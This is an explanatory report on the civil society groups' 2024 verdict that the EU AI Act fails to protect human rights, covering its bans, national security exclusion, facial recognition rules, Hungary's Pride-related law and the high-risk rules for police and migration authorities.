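# The 2024 civil society verdict that the EU AI Act fails to protect human rights

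## The joint analysis and the law it judged

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. On 3 April 2024, European Digital Rights (EDRi) and its partner groups published a joint analysis of the law's final text, *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights*. They credited the Act with some gains but concluded that it leaves people unprotected where the risk to their rights is greatest, because it has exemptions for police, migration and national security authorities and only partly bans biometric surveillance.

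### How the AI Act works

The Act's requirements for an AI system depend first on whether the Act covers the system, then on whether it bans what the system is for, and, if not, on whether the system counts as high-risk.

Article 2 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act defines what the law covers. The law applies to providers, who develop a system and put it on the market under their own name, if they supply it in the EU, wherever they are based. It also applies to deployers, who use a system in their work, such as police forces and banks, if they are in the EU. Providers and deployers elsewhere are covered when someone in the EU uses the system's output. The law excludes systems that serve only scientific research and those that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes.

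The European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, a page of questions and answers on the Act, lists what Article 5 bans: manipulation, the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, social scoring, predicting from profiling alone that an individual will commit a crime, and indiscriminate scraping of the internet or CCTV footage to build facial recognition databases. Emotion recognition is banned only in workplaces and schools, and the ban on live facial recognition by police in public places has exceptions. A large company that breaks a ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

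A system that clears both hurdles can still be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical software (Annex I), or its purpose may be listed in Annex III, which covers eight sensitive areas, including education, employment, credit, law enforcement and migration. The law permits high-risk systems on certain conditions. The provider must manage risks, control data quality, document the system, design it for human oversight and put it through a conformity assessment before sale. The deployer must follow the instructions and assign someone to oversee the system. Most other systems carry no new duties, apart from disclosure rules for things like chatbots and deepfakes. General-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and underlie many products, have their own rules.

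The law took more than three years to go from proposal to entry into force. The legislative dates in this table come from European Sources Online's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2024). The vote count comes from the European Parliament's press release *Artificial Intelligence Act*, and the date of entry into force comes from the European Commission.

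| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the Act |
| 6 December 2022 | The Council, which represents the member states, agrees its position |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament agrees its position |
| 9 December 2023 | Parliament and Council reach a political deal |
| 13 March 2024 | Parliament approves the text by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions |
| 3 April 2024 | EDRi and its partners publish the joint analysis |
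| 21 May 2024 | The Council adopts the Act |
| 12 July 2024 | The Act appears in the EU's Official Journal |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | The bans start to apply |
| 2 August 2025 | The rules for general-purpose models start to apply |

The high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026 and August 2027, until the European Parliament and Council of the European Union postponed them through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), or AI Omnibus. According to EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for most Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

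The groups worked from the version of 6 March 2024, before lawyer-linguists had finished checking it, so some details in their analysis differ from the published law. For example, they cite the accessibility duty as "Article 16 (ja)", which is now Article 16(l). They also expected formal adoption in April and thought the bans might apply "as soon as November", but the Council adopted the law in late May and the bans began to apply in February 2025.

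### Authors and method

Tech Policy Press' *The Real Brussels Effect and Responsible Global Use of AI* describes EDRi as a collective of NGOs, experts and advocates. EDRi coordinated the coalition of digital rights, human rights and social justice groups that had campaigned on the Act for three years. Several of the partners are also EDRi members, so the list of organisations is somewhat less varied than it looks.

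The analysis lists eleven contributors: Ella Jakubowska of EDRi, Kave Noori of the European Disability Forum, Mher Hakobyan of Amnesty International, Karolina Iwańska of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), Kilian Vieth-Ditlmann and Nikolett Aszódi of AlgorithmWatch, Judith Membrives Llorens of Lafede.cat and Algorights, Caterina Rodelli and Daniel Leufer of Access Now, Nadia Benaissa of Bits of Freedom, and Ilaria Fevola of ARTICLE 19. They thanked Sarah Chander of the Equinox Racial Justice Institute for leading the group.

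EDRi described the piece as a round-up of how the Act fares against the coalition's "collective demands". In each of its three parts, a demand the coalition had made of lawmakers is followed by the question "How did they do?" The first demand was for accountability, transparency, accessibility and redress for the people whom AI systems affect. The second was for limits on surveillance by national security, police and migration authorities. The third was for resistance to lobbying by large technology companies, and for action on AI's environmental effects. In the copy that Aszódi (2024) posted for AlgorithmWatch, the third heading mentions loopholes instead of the environment.

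The groups judged the Act against their campaign's aims. They could hardly have judged it by observed harm, since no part of it was in force in April 2024, and what they wrote about how complaints would work, or how police would use an exception, was a forecast from the wording. Their standard was also demanding. The coalition wanted a complete ban on biometric surveillance in public space, and by that standard a ban with exceptions is a failure. Parliament described the same provision as a prohibition in principle with narrowly defined exceptions. Someone who shares Parliament's aims can accept nearly everything the groups reported about the text and still reject their verdict, so it helps to consider their interpretation of the law separately from that verdict.

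### The gains the groups credited

The groups' clearest success was on disability. Providers of high-risk systems must meet accessibility requirements. In the joint analysis, the groups count this demand as fulfilled, though they wanted the requirements to cover lower-risk systems too.

They also claimed a win on the EU database of high-risk systems. The original proposal required only providers to register. Under the final Act, public authorities, or bodies acting for them, must also register their use of such systems, with a summary of the expected effects on fundamental rights and data protection. Private companies need not register their use, and police and migration authorities register theirs only in a section closed to the public.

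Those summaries draw on the fundamental rights impact assessment, which certain deployers must complete before they first use a high-risk system. The duty applies to public bodies, private operators of public services, and firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. By their own account, the groups convinced the EU institutions that the assessment was needed. They doubted that it would prevent violations, because the text does not explicitly require deployers to decide whether the risks they list are acceptable.

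The groups praised other parts of the Act more grudgingly. They welcomed a new duty on makers of large general-purpose models to document energy use, and called the partial bans an important signal that the EU was prepared to draw red lines. They had asked for a whole section on the rights of affected persons and got a shorter chapter on remedies, with a right to complain to a market surveillance authority (the national body that enforces the Act) and a right to an explanation of some decisions.

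Most of these gains give regulators, and sometimes the public, information about who uses a system and the expected effects. Whether that information restrains anyone depends on who reads the filings and what powers they have.

### Exporting what the EU bans

One criticism is that the Act does not set out to protect people outside the EU. A company in the EU may sell abroad a system that the Act bans at home, or export a high-risk system without the technical and transparency safeguards that European buyers would get. The groups called this a double standard.

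The joint analysis is correct about the text of the Act. Article 2 covers a provider that places a system on the market or puts it into service, and the Act defines both terms by reference to the Union. A firm that builds a system in France and ships it only to a ministry outside the EU does neither. Developing the system doesn't bring the firm under the Act either, because Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a system reaches the market. The ministry, as deployer, is also outside the Act unless someone in the EU uses the results. A foreign operator whose system produces output for use in the EU, however, does come under the Act. AlgorithmWatch's *As of February 2025* (2025) noted both the export gap and the rule for foreign operators when the bans began to apply. The gap seems to be limited to selling, since a European company that itself ran a prohibited system from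 an office in the EU, even for a client abroad, would arguably be a deployer in the Union and so bound by the ban.

The lack of export rules fits the Act's focus on the EU's internal market. According to the first recital of the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), the law aims to improve that market and protect against the harmful effects of AI systems "in the Union". Other EU product rules have the same gap. Greenpeace publicised a call by 117 signatories to stop companies exporting goods that Europe has banned for safety reasons, with examples ranging from pesticides and children's toys to intrusive AI. But the Act's recitals also promise global leadership in "secure, trustworthy and ethical" AI, and Hakobyan quoted that phrase against lawmakers during negotiations, in Amnesty International's *Lawmakers reluctant to stop EU companies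 profiting from surveillance and abuse*. Jakubowska told Computer Weekly that the missing export rules showed the "limited thinking" behind the Act.

How much harm the gap allows is much less clear. Hakobyan pointed to surveillance systems from French, Swedish and Dutch companies that Chinese authorities had used against Uyghurs, and to Dutch-made cameras that police used in occupied East Jerusalem. These cases show that European firms have supplied abusive surveillance, but they predate the Act, and a camera is not in itself an AI system, let alone a banned one.

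*Research reveals that EU AI rules stop at its borders* (Nashif, 2026) provides more recent evidence. Nadim Nashif directs 7amleh, a Palestinian digital rights group whose researchers traced how European money and technology reach governments in West Asia and North Africa. European companies sell facial recognition and biometric tools directly to governments in the region, he writes, with no binding duty to check the human rights consequences before or after the sale. He wants the AI Act extended to exports, though much of what he reports concerns research grants, defence funding and migration agreements, which an export clause would not affect. He also goes too far in describing the EU's digital rules in general as failing to follow technology across borders. He includes the Dual-Use Regulation among them, but it is an export control law and lets member states demand licences for some surveillance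 technology. His criticism is better supported for the directive that makes large companies examine their human rights impacts. In November 2025 Parliament voted to raise the directive's threshold to 5,000 employees, which by his account exempts the vast majority of European technology companies.

Closing the export gap would take more than a line in Article 2, because several of the bans apply only to a use in a particular setting. The same emotion recognition software is illegal in a Belgian classroom but permitted at a Belgian border post, so a customs officer often could not tell from the product whether its use would be banned in the EU. An export rule would have to depend on how the buyer intends to use the system. The difficulty is smaller for high-risk systems, because the provider's safeguards could be exported with the product.

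In 2026, lawmakers used the AI Omnibus to change other paragraphs of Article 2 but left the territorial rule as it was. EDRi complained that June that they had added bans on AI that generates intimate images without consent and on AI that generates child sexual abuse material, but had not stopped exports of prohibited systems.

### Thin rules on the environment

The first recital also lists environmental protection among the values the Act is to safeguard, but few duties follow from it. The Commission's original draft had none on energy, and the groups objected that companies were keeping AI's environmental effects secret, which made it hard to measure the damage or design policy against it.

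The final text requires providers of general-purpose models to document their energy consumption and allows the Commission to develop a method for comparing the figures. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk, must also assess energy efficiency, according to the European Commission. The Act also provides for technical standards on reporting, meant to reduce the energy and other resources that high-risk systems consume over their lifetime and to encourage energy-efficient development of general-purpose models.

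The groups called these provisions a tentative first step and complained mainly that they were too narrow. The Act requires providers to record energy use, but it has no comparable duty for the water that data centres consume or the mining behind the hardware, and it sets no limit on any of the three. The energy duty is also weak by the groups' own standards, because providers record the figure in technical documentation that they keep for regulators to request, and it need not become public.

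The work has also moved slowly. Before the AI Omnibus passed, the European Commission was still planning to ask the European standards bodies for the reporting standard in 2026. Its first progress report on energy-efficient models, in which it must also consider whether binding measures are needed, is due in August 2028, two years after the Act's general date of application. This is probably the least disputed criticism in the joint analysis, since the Commission's own description of the rules includes no binding cut in energy use.

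### Companion statements

Several of the groups also published statements of their own. Access Now's *The EU AI Act* (2024), issued on the day of Parliament's vote, called the law "an unambitious piece of product safety legislation" and said that Parliament had entered the final negotiations with a very strong text but lost much of it to lobbying by industry and law enforcement. Amnesty International, responding to the same vote, urged governments outside the EU to learn from the Act's failures when writing their own laws. ECNL's *Packed with loopholes* (2024), written with Liberties and the European Civic Forum and published on the same day as the joint analysis, looked at the rule of law and civic space. It added that civil society organisations can represent victims only where consumer rights are at stake, so a group could file a complaint for people harmed by credit scoring, but not for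 protesters whom police had tracked with facial recognition. The three organisations also objected that rights groups had little access to the Council and the closing negotiations, and they asked for a binding framework for civil dialogue.

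## National security and the partial bans on biometric surveillance

### The national security exclusion

Article 2(3) excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes from the Act, whatever type of organisation uses them. The exclusion therefore covers both an intelligence service and a contractor that runs such a system for it. In the joint analysis, Amnesty International and its partners called this a blanket exemption. They warned that a government could cite national security to introduce biometric mass surveillance without assessing its effect on fundamental rights, meeting the Act's technical standards or checking the system for discrimination. They were also concerned that member states lack clear procedures for verifying that a threat is serious enough to justify the system.

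The groups argued that the EU treaties do not justify such a broad exclusion and that it contradicts the case law of the Court of Justice. They accepted that national security can justify an exception, but only case by case. The judgments that best support them are *Privacy International* and *La Quadrature du Net*, both of 6 October 2020. These cases concerned British, French and Belgian laws that made phone and internet companies store customers' data or pass it to security agencies. Governments argued that national security put such laws outside EU law, but the Court held that a member state cannot escape EU law merely by citing national security. It ruled out general and indiscriminate transfers of data to the agencies. Its test for general storage was close to the one the groups wanted. A state may require such storage only while it faces a serious threat that is genuine and either present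 or foreseeable, for a limited time, and with review by a court or independent body.

The reply rests on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, under which national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". Recital 24 of the AI Act cites that article to justify the exclusion. The 2020 rulings are also an imperfect precedent for AI. The Court was interpreting an existing directive on privacy in electronic communications, which covered the disputed laws because they imposed duties on companies. The Court said the directive does not apply where a state intercepts communications itself without imposing such duties. Lawmakers excluded the whole field of national security from the AI Act, so a state that uses the exclusion is not evading any rule in the Act. The rulings suggest that lawmakers could have regulated at least the companies that supply intelligence services,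 but not that they had to.

The groups therefore overstated the legal case, though their objection to the policy is still valid. They also exaggerated in calling national security "a largely digital rights-free zone", because national constitutions and the European Convention on Human Rights still bind intelligence services. People do lose the Act's own protections, such as testing and documentation before anyone uses a system on them.

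The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. Under recital 24, a system sold for both intelligence work and policing must comply with the Act. A system built only for intelligence work comes under the Act once someone uses it for law enforcement or public security, even temporarily. But outsiders can rarely check what an intelligence service does with its software.

### Live facial recognition

Article 5(1)(h) bans the use of real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement, unless it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

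- searching for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- finding or identifying someone suspected of an offence listed in Annex II, such as murder, rape or armed robbery, if national law sets a maximum sentence of at least four years.

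Police may use the system only to confirm the identity of a person they are specifically looking for. They must first complete a fundamental rights impact assessment, register the system and get authorisation from a judge or an independent administrative authority. In an urgent case they may start without authorisation but must request it within 24 hours. If the judge or authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data and results.

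None of this is available to police unless their country has passed a law allowing it. Member states may authorise all the permitted uses, some of them or none, and must notify the Commission of their rules within 30 days of adopting them. According to recitals 40 and 41, Ireland and Denmark are not bound by the rules on live recognition by police or the authorisation rule for retrospective recognition, because of their opt-outs from EU justice policy.

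The groups wrote that the Act "paves the way to legalise" some live uses for the first time in the EU. Strictly speaking, the Act does not legalise any of them, because its recitals state that it is not itself a legal basis for processing people's data. A police force without a national law has no more power than before. The Act also cut the permitted purposes for live recognition to three. Previously, under the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016, which governs how police handle personal data, a state could authorise biometric processing for any policing purpose if it was strictly necessary and had appropriate safeguards.

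The groups' claim that the Act "paves the way" for live recognition is about politics as well as law, and on the politics they have a point. A government that wants live recognition can now copy a list of purposes that the EU has already approved. The German state of Hesse amended its police law in December 2024, and police in Frankfurt began live recognition near the main station in July 2025. Their targets, including missing people, trafficking victims and people thought to pose a terrorist threat, closely match the Act's list, though Hesse might have passed such a law without the Act.

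### Emotion recognition, categorisation and crime prediction

The groups wrote that the Act prohibits emotion recognition and biometric categorisation in workplaces and schools but allows police and migration authorities to use both. This is accurate only for emotion recognition, which Article 5(1)(f) prohibits in those settings except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere, the Act treats emotion recognition as high-risk, and police may use it.

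The ban on biometric categorisation applies in every setting. Article 5(1)(g) bans systems that use biometric data, such as a face, to infer a person's race, sexual orientation, sex life, political views, religious or philosophical beliefs, or membership of a trade union. A police force that scanned a crowd to guess who was gay would break it. There is an exception for labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets, and for categorising biometric data in law enforcement. The law enforcement part is badly drafted, so how much it lets police do is disputed. The groups were right that the Act allows police more than others, but by merging the two bans they made the one on categorisation look much narrower than it is. They could instead have criticised its list of traits, which omits disability and gender identity.

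The AI Act bans crime prediction only partially. Article 5(1)(d) covers only predictions about a person that rest solely on profiling or on personality traits, so police can avoid the ban by adding other evidence. The Act also permits systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime when that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts. The ban doesn't cover predictions about places, so software that sends more patrols to a poor neighbourhood remains lawful under Article 5.

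### Searching recordings

The Act classifies retrospective identification, in which police run recognition software on existing footage, as high-risk but does not prohibit it. It treats live systems more strictly because, according to Recital 32, their effect is immediate and they leave limited opportunity for further checks or corrections. The groups answered that a delay does not reduce the intrusion. Their objection is strong where footage is kept for a long time, because police can then trace a person's movements over weeks, including to protests, clinics and places of worship.

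Under Article 26(10), police who use biometric identification software to search for a person suspected or convicted of a crime must request authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours, from a judge or from an administrative authority whose decisions the courts can review. They need no authorisation for the initial identification of a potential suspect if they rely on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. This exemption covers what is probably the most common use, identifying a face on CCTV. Police may not use the software in an untargeted way, with no link to a crime, a criminal proceeding, a genuine threat of a crime or a specific missing person. They also may not take a decision that harms someone legally on the basis of a match alone.

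The joint analysis objected that this rule allows searches on suspicion of any crime. That is correct, since Article 26(10) has no list of serious offences and no minimum sentence, so shoplifting qualifies. The analysis also objected that the threshold is lower than data protection law already requires. But Article 26(10) applies "without prejudice" to the Law Enforcement Directive, so police must still meet the directive's test of strict necessity, and the article itself limits each use to what is strictly necessary for investigating a specific offence. The Act adds a weaker condition to the directive's test rather than replacing it. The risk is that police treat the weaker condition as sufficient in practice.

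The AI Omnibus postponed Article 26(10) along with other duties, so only data protection law and national law restrict retrospective searches until December 2027.

### One camera network, three sets of rules

Suppose police are looking for a man who stole a phone at a city's main station. If they connected the cameras around the station to live facial recognition to catch him when he returned, they would break Article 5, because theft is not listed in Annex II. If he had robbed someone at gunpoint, they could do it, provided that national law allowed it, the offence carried a long enough sentence, and a judge or independent authority approved.

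The next day, the same police compare the man's face in the recording of the theft with a database of photographs, which the Act permits. Once Article 26(10) applies, they will not need authorisation to initially identify a suspect from the footage, but they will need it if they then search the rest of the city's recordings to find out where the suspect has been.

An intelligence service could connect to the same cameras and run the software live, every day, on everyone who passes, to look for foreign spies. If that is the only purpose, the AI Act does not apply, and the limits come from national law and the European Convention on Human Rights. If the service also used the system to find the phone thief for the police, the Act would cover that use, and Article 5 would ban it.

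In this example, the applicable rule depends on timing and purpose. The cameras and software could be identical in all three cases, and the man at the station would have no way to tell which rule applied to him.

### The Commission's guidelines

The Act bans live identification but not retrospective identification, so the scope of the ban depends on how the Act separates the two. It defines a real-time system as one that captures, compares and identifies "without a significant delay". The definition includes short delays, so that police cannot avoid the ban by waiting a moment, but the Act does not define "significant".

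In January 2025, 23 organisations and four academics asked the Commission to settle this and other questions in its forthcoming guidelines. Their letter, EDRi's *Human rights and justice must be at the heart*, proposed that a delay should count as significant only if it lasts at least 24 hours. The Commission published its guidelines on prohibited practices on 4 February 2025, two days after the bans began to apply. The guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice ultimately decides what the Act means.

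| Request in the letter | Result in the guidelines |
|---|---|
| A minimum of 24 hours for a "significant delay" | No fixed period: a delay is significant at least once the person has probably left the place |
| Extend the ban on live identification to developing systems for export | Not adopted: the ban covers only use |
| Extend the crime prediction ban to behaviour with administrative consequences | Not adopted: predictions of administrative offences are outside the ban |
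| Stop emotion recognition tools such as "aggression detection" passing as safety equipment | Partly met: the safety exception is narrow and covers protecting life and health, not property |
| Allow biometric labelling and filtering only in law enforcement | Not adopted: other users may also label lawfully acquired data |
| Apply the social scoring ban to welfare systems | Largely met: one example of banned scoring is predicting benefit fraud from unrelated personal characteristics |

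The groups did best on social scoring, which the joint analysis had barely discussed, and lost most of what they asked for on policing. The Act treats live identification as worse because police can act on a match while the person is still there, and the Commission's reading of "significant delay" fits that reasoning. A fixed 24-hour threshold would have been easier to enforce, but it has no basis in the Act's wording. It would also have put a search on the evening after a bombing under the strict rules for live use. The drawback of the Commission's approach is clearest at a demonstration. If police film a march that breaks up at five o'clock and identify the marchers at seven, the identification is probably permitted.

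### Hungary's facial recognition law

Six weeks after the bans began to apply, Hungary passed a law, meant to stop Pride marches, that tested this boundary. The Hungarian National Assembly's *Act III of 2025* (2025) prohibited assemblies that break the country's child protection law, which since 2021 had restricted the depiction of homosexuality and gender change to minors. Anyone who stays at such an assembly after police announce that it is prohibited commits an infraction, an offence less serious than a crime. Offenders are fined and cannot do community service instead, and the state spends the money on child protection.

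The law also expanded who police can identify by facial recognition. Previously, they could use automated matching only for crimes and for infractions punishable by confinement. From 15 April 2025 they could use it for every infraction. EDRi and its partners argued in a legal analysis that this breaches the AI Act, the Law Enforcement Directive and the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, and noted that it covers jaywalking.

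Whether the Hungarian system breaches Article 5 depends mainly on whether it works in real time. Under the Hungarian law, an authority that has an image asks a separate body to analyse it, which sounds retrospective. Liberties, a European network of civil liberties groups, replied that the system can use newly generated images and match them automatically through a direct connection to the Hungarian Institute for Forensic Sciences. Act III gives this reading some support, because one stated purpose of the facial image register is "to interrupt the act", which is hard to do unless police can identify someone while the act is still going on. But the system could also be used more slowly, and the law doesn't specify how quickly it must work.

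If police did use facial recognition live on marchers, they would fairly clearly breach the Act, because attending a prohibited march carries only a fine and is not an Annex II crime. According to heise's *Pride parades*, Laura Caroli argued that Hungary would still violate the Act if it invoked national security or presented Pride as a terrorist threat. The Act defines law enforcement by reference to criminal offences, so Hungary could offer the more technical defence that infractions are not criminal. The groups anticipated this and pointed out that Hungarian data protection law itself counts processing data on infractions as law enforcement.

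If the police work only from recordings, Article 5 does not apply. Article 26(10) would restrict this by requiring a link to a crime, a criminal proceeding or a missing person, but it does not apply until December 2027. Until then, the groups would have to rely on data protection law and the Charter.

The Commission did not choose between the two readings. Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance* reports that a spokesperson said legality would depend on whether the police used real-time or retrospective recognition. This was correct as a statement of the law, but it left open who would find out what the police were doing.

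Budapest Pride went ahead in June 2025 as a municipal cultural event, with a record crowd. ECNL's *The Commission must uphold the AI Act and fundamental freedoms in Hungary* (2025) explained that the smaller march in Pécs on 4 October was the first to fall fully under the new rules. Police banned it and Hungary's highest court, the Kúria, upheld the ban, but people marched anyway. ECNL, Liberties and the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union asked the Commission to open an infringement procedure and seek an interim order from the Court of Justice against the use of the laws. A year after the law passed, ECNL's *Challenging facial recognition in Hungary* reported that the use of facial recognition "remains unchallenged" and that people had seen facial recognition vans at both marches. These sightings do not prove that police matched anyone's face, let alone that they did so live.

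Péter Magyar's Tisza party defeated Viktor Orbán's government in the April 2026 election. eucrim's *Hungary* reports that on 21 April the Court of Justice ruled that the 2021 child protection law violated EU law. The ruling undermined the assembly ban that the police had received the new power to enforce, although the case did not concern facial recognition.

The facial recognition power outlasted the change of government. On 18 June 2026, several civil society organisations asked the new parliament to remove it. In the Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *A gyülekezési joggal kapcsolatos jogszabály-módosítási javaslatok* (2026), a set of proposals for reforming the law on assembly, they called for an immediate return to the limits that applied before Act III, followed by a public consultation on which offences justify facial recognition. Hegyi (2026) asked for a stricter limit in *A tiltakozás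 alapjog!*, a paper for the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union, arguing that police should use the technology at assemblies only to identify people who commit violence.

Hegyi also described a problem that affects demonstrations other than Pride. When a demonstration overruns its agreed time or place, police often use cordons, mass identity checks and infraction proceedings, for which they may also use facial recognition. They therefore often do not need to disperse the crowd formally, and unless they do, the organisers cannot bring the special court action that Hungarian law provides for assemblies.

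On 13 October 2026, parliament voted 139 to 51 to revise the child protection law (Bayer, *Kurswechsel in Ungarn*, 2026). The amendments removed the restrictions on depicting sexual and gender diversity, and with them most of the basis for banning Pride. That year's march had already taken place without restrictions (Robson, *Hungary votes to scrap key Orbán-era anti-LGBTQ+ measures*, 2026). But a separate law on facial image analysis contains the power to identify people for any infraction. Neither Robson nor Meduza's *Hungary’s parliament removes Viktor Orbán-era LGBTQ ‘propaganda’ restrictions* (2026) mentions a change to that law, so the power may well have survived the vote, though neither article confirms this. Robson describes the amendments as part of a broader package of reforms, and Meduza reports that human rights advocates are calling for a review of other discriminatory provisions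 from the Orbán years.

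## High-risk rules for police and migration authorities

The bans leave most police and border uses of AI lawful, so people's protection depends largely on the high-risk rules. These rules determine which systems are high-risk, require providers and users to register them, make public authorities assess their effect on people's rights, and give the people affected ways to complain or ask for an explanation. Police and migration authorities get special treatment under several of these rules. This section describes the rules as adopted in 2024, though the AI Omnibus has since postponed their application to Annex III systems until December 2027.

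To see how the high-risk rules work, suppose a national border agency buys software that combines a traveller's personal history, travel patterns and watch-list matches into a risk score. Border guards use the score to decide whom to question further.

### What these authorities use

Similar software is planned for the whole EU. *Automating Authority*, published in April 2025 by the London civil liberties group Statewatch, describes the AI that European police and border agencies use or are building. Statewatch obtained many of its documents through access requests. *Automating Authority* openly opposes the spread of this technology but reports finding no "smoking guns".

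eu-LISA, the agency that runs the EU's migration and police databases, has the most far-reaching project. It is building automated profiling for people who apply for a short-stay visa and people who need no visa but will need a travel authorisation from a new system called ETIAS. Officials will use statistics on past travellers, such as how many overstayed, to help choose risk indicators. These combine details such as age range, sex, nationality, place of residence and occupation, and the system will flag applicants who match them. In a November 2022 research study, contractors suggested further uses to eu-LISA and the EU border agency Frontex, including software that would mark anyone who deviated from "normal" behaviour as suspicious. Statewatch does not report that anyone has built this software.

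In 2021 Europol, the EU police agency, reported using facial recognition, machine translation and software that extracts identities from its files. The EU Asylum Agency is developing a tool to help identify asylum seekers' nationality from the way they speak.

### Which systems count as high-risk

Annex III lists five police uses: assessing someone's risk of becoming a crime victim, lie detection, judging the reliability of evidence, assessing the risk that someone will offend or reoffend, and profiling people during an investigation. It lists four uses in migration: lie detection, assessing the risk that a person entering the EU poses, helping officials examine asylum, visa and residence applications, and detecting, recognising or identifying people other than by verifying travel documents. A tool with any other purpose is not subject to the high-risk duties unless it falls under another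 entry, such as the one on biometrics.

Amnesty International and its partners objected that the list leaves out forecasting tools, fingerprint scanners and other biometric identification that does not work at a distance. The most detailed guide to the list is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), presented in May 2026, more than three months after the legal deadline. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026), a commentary by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, notes that the guidelines have no formal timetable for adoption and will not be binding even in their final version. They were still a draft when the law firm Paul, Weiss (2026) reviewed them in July, and the Commission appears not to have finalised them by early December.

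The draft supports the groups' criticism on forecasting. Under its reading, software that uses aggregate data to predict migration flows is not high-risk, provided that nobody can identify individuals from the results. A government could use such a forecast to decide where to send patrols and turn people back, and the provider would have no high-risk duties. The high-risk list does cover surveillance towers, drones and satellite services that detect people approaching a border and alert a patrol.

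The objection about fingerprint scanners is weaker. The migration entry on identifying people is not limited to identification at a distance, and the European Commission mentions fingerprints among the techniques that systems under the migration entries may use. An AI system that identifies migrants by searching for their fingerprints in Eurodac, the EU's asylum fingerprint database, would therefore seem to be high-risk. The list leaves out simple verification, such as comparing a traveller's face with the photograph on their passport chip.

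Article 6(3) lets a provider declare that a listed system is not high-risk if the system only performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already completed, detects patterns in past decisions, or prepares material for an assessment. The original proposal had no such exception. The civil society groups blamed industry lobbying for the change and wrote that it had turned classification into "a self-regulatory exercise". The provider does make the decision without a prior outside check, but a regulator can later overrule it and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

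The filter does not exempt listed systems that profile people, which are always high-risk. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as their behaviour, reliability or movements. Many of the tools that worried the groups do this. The Commission's draft interprets the filter's four conditions narrowly. Under this reading, a provider cannot avoid the rules by adding a human reviewer or by splitting a system into parts that look harmless separately. For example, if one program calculates overstay rates by route and another applies them to named travellers, the Commission treats the two together as high-risk.

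The draft lets providers exempt asylum interview software that transcribes an applicant's statements or highlights word-for-word differences between two of them. The exemption does not apply if the software labels those differences as a credibility problem. According to Statewatch, the EU Asylum Agency had asked whether transcription tools would be high-risk, and the draft gives at least a provisional answer.

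The filter's main weakness is that it depends on how much a system influences a decision, not on how intrusive the system is. The Commission suggests that software which searches a person's electronic devices for data on their travel route could be merely preparatory if it presents all the location data without favouring any of it. Most people would probably find that search more invasive than a risk score.

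The border agency's scoring software is clearly high-risk. The Commission gives an almost identical tool as an example, and the provider cannot use the filter because the software profiles travellers. But the agency might avoid the rules by scoring cars instead. Software that uses number plates and journey times is high-risk if it raises an alert about a named traveller, but not if it only sends the car for a technical inspection, even if guards routinely check the passengers as well.

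### The closed register

The European Commission's *Article 49*, the official text of the registration rule, puts entries for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control systems in a secure section of the EU database, which only the Commission and the responsible supervisory authorities can read. These entries are also shorter. The table compares them with the full list of details adopted in 2024, which Statewatch's *Annex II* reproduces.

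| Who registers | What the closed section contains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a high-risk system | Provider's details, system's name, purpose and status, countries where it is available | Data used and operating logic, any certificate, declaration of conformity, instructions for use |
| Provider that has declared a listed system not high-risk | The same basic details | The condition it relied on and its reasons |
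| Authority using a high-risk system | Its contact details and a link to the provider's entry | Summaries of the fundamental rights and data protection impact assessments |
| Provider testing a system in real conditions | Names, a brief description, and whether the test has stopped | Summary of the test plan |

The joint analysis slightly overstated one weakness in these rules and slightly understated another. The groups wrote that providers who use the filter for a police or migration system need not register an explanation, and that this would lead to "free and deregulated procurement". These providers do leave their reasons out of the register, but they must still register the system, write the reasons down and give them to a regulator on request. The groups also wrote that all information about these authorities' use of AI would be in the non-public database, but the summary of the impact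 assessment is left out of that database too.

Officials defend secrecy on the grounds that publicity can damage investigations. The Act restricts the sharing of "sensitive operational data", meaning data about police work whose disclosure "could jeopardise the integrity of criminal proceedings". This is a good reason to hide whom the police are watching but a weaker one to hide the register, because a system's name and general purpose reveal little about any particular case, and an official examining an asylum application is not usually investigating a crime. Statewatch accepts secrecy about individual investigations but argues that the public should know which methods the police use.

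A government could justify keeping a scoring tool's operating logic from the public by arguing that smugglers who understood the tool would learn to evade it. That argument would not justify hiding the tool's existence from the public, or explain why the operating logic is missing from a section that only regulators can read.

Police lobbying probably contributed to these exceptions. Statewatch cites a document crediting the European Clearing Board, an informal group set up by senior police officers, with "important changes" in the Council's position. These included an exception to the requirement to publish the systems that police use or develop. This claim came from the police side, which had some reason to exaggerate its influence, but the final law contains such an exception.

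The company would register the scoring software and its purpose, and the agency would register as a user. A journalist would find neither entry in the public database, and although a regulator could find both, they would not show what data the score is based on.

### The impact assessment

The border agency must complete a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27 before it first uses the software. The assessment must describe how, how often and for how long the agency will use the software, which groups the software is likely to affect, and the specific risks of harm to them. It must also explain how staff will oversee the software and what the agency will do if any of these harms occur, including how it will handle complaints. The agency then sends the results to the market surveillance authority.

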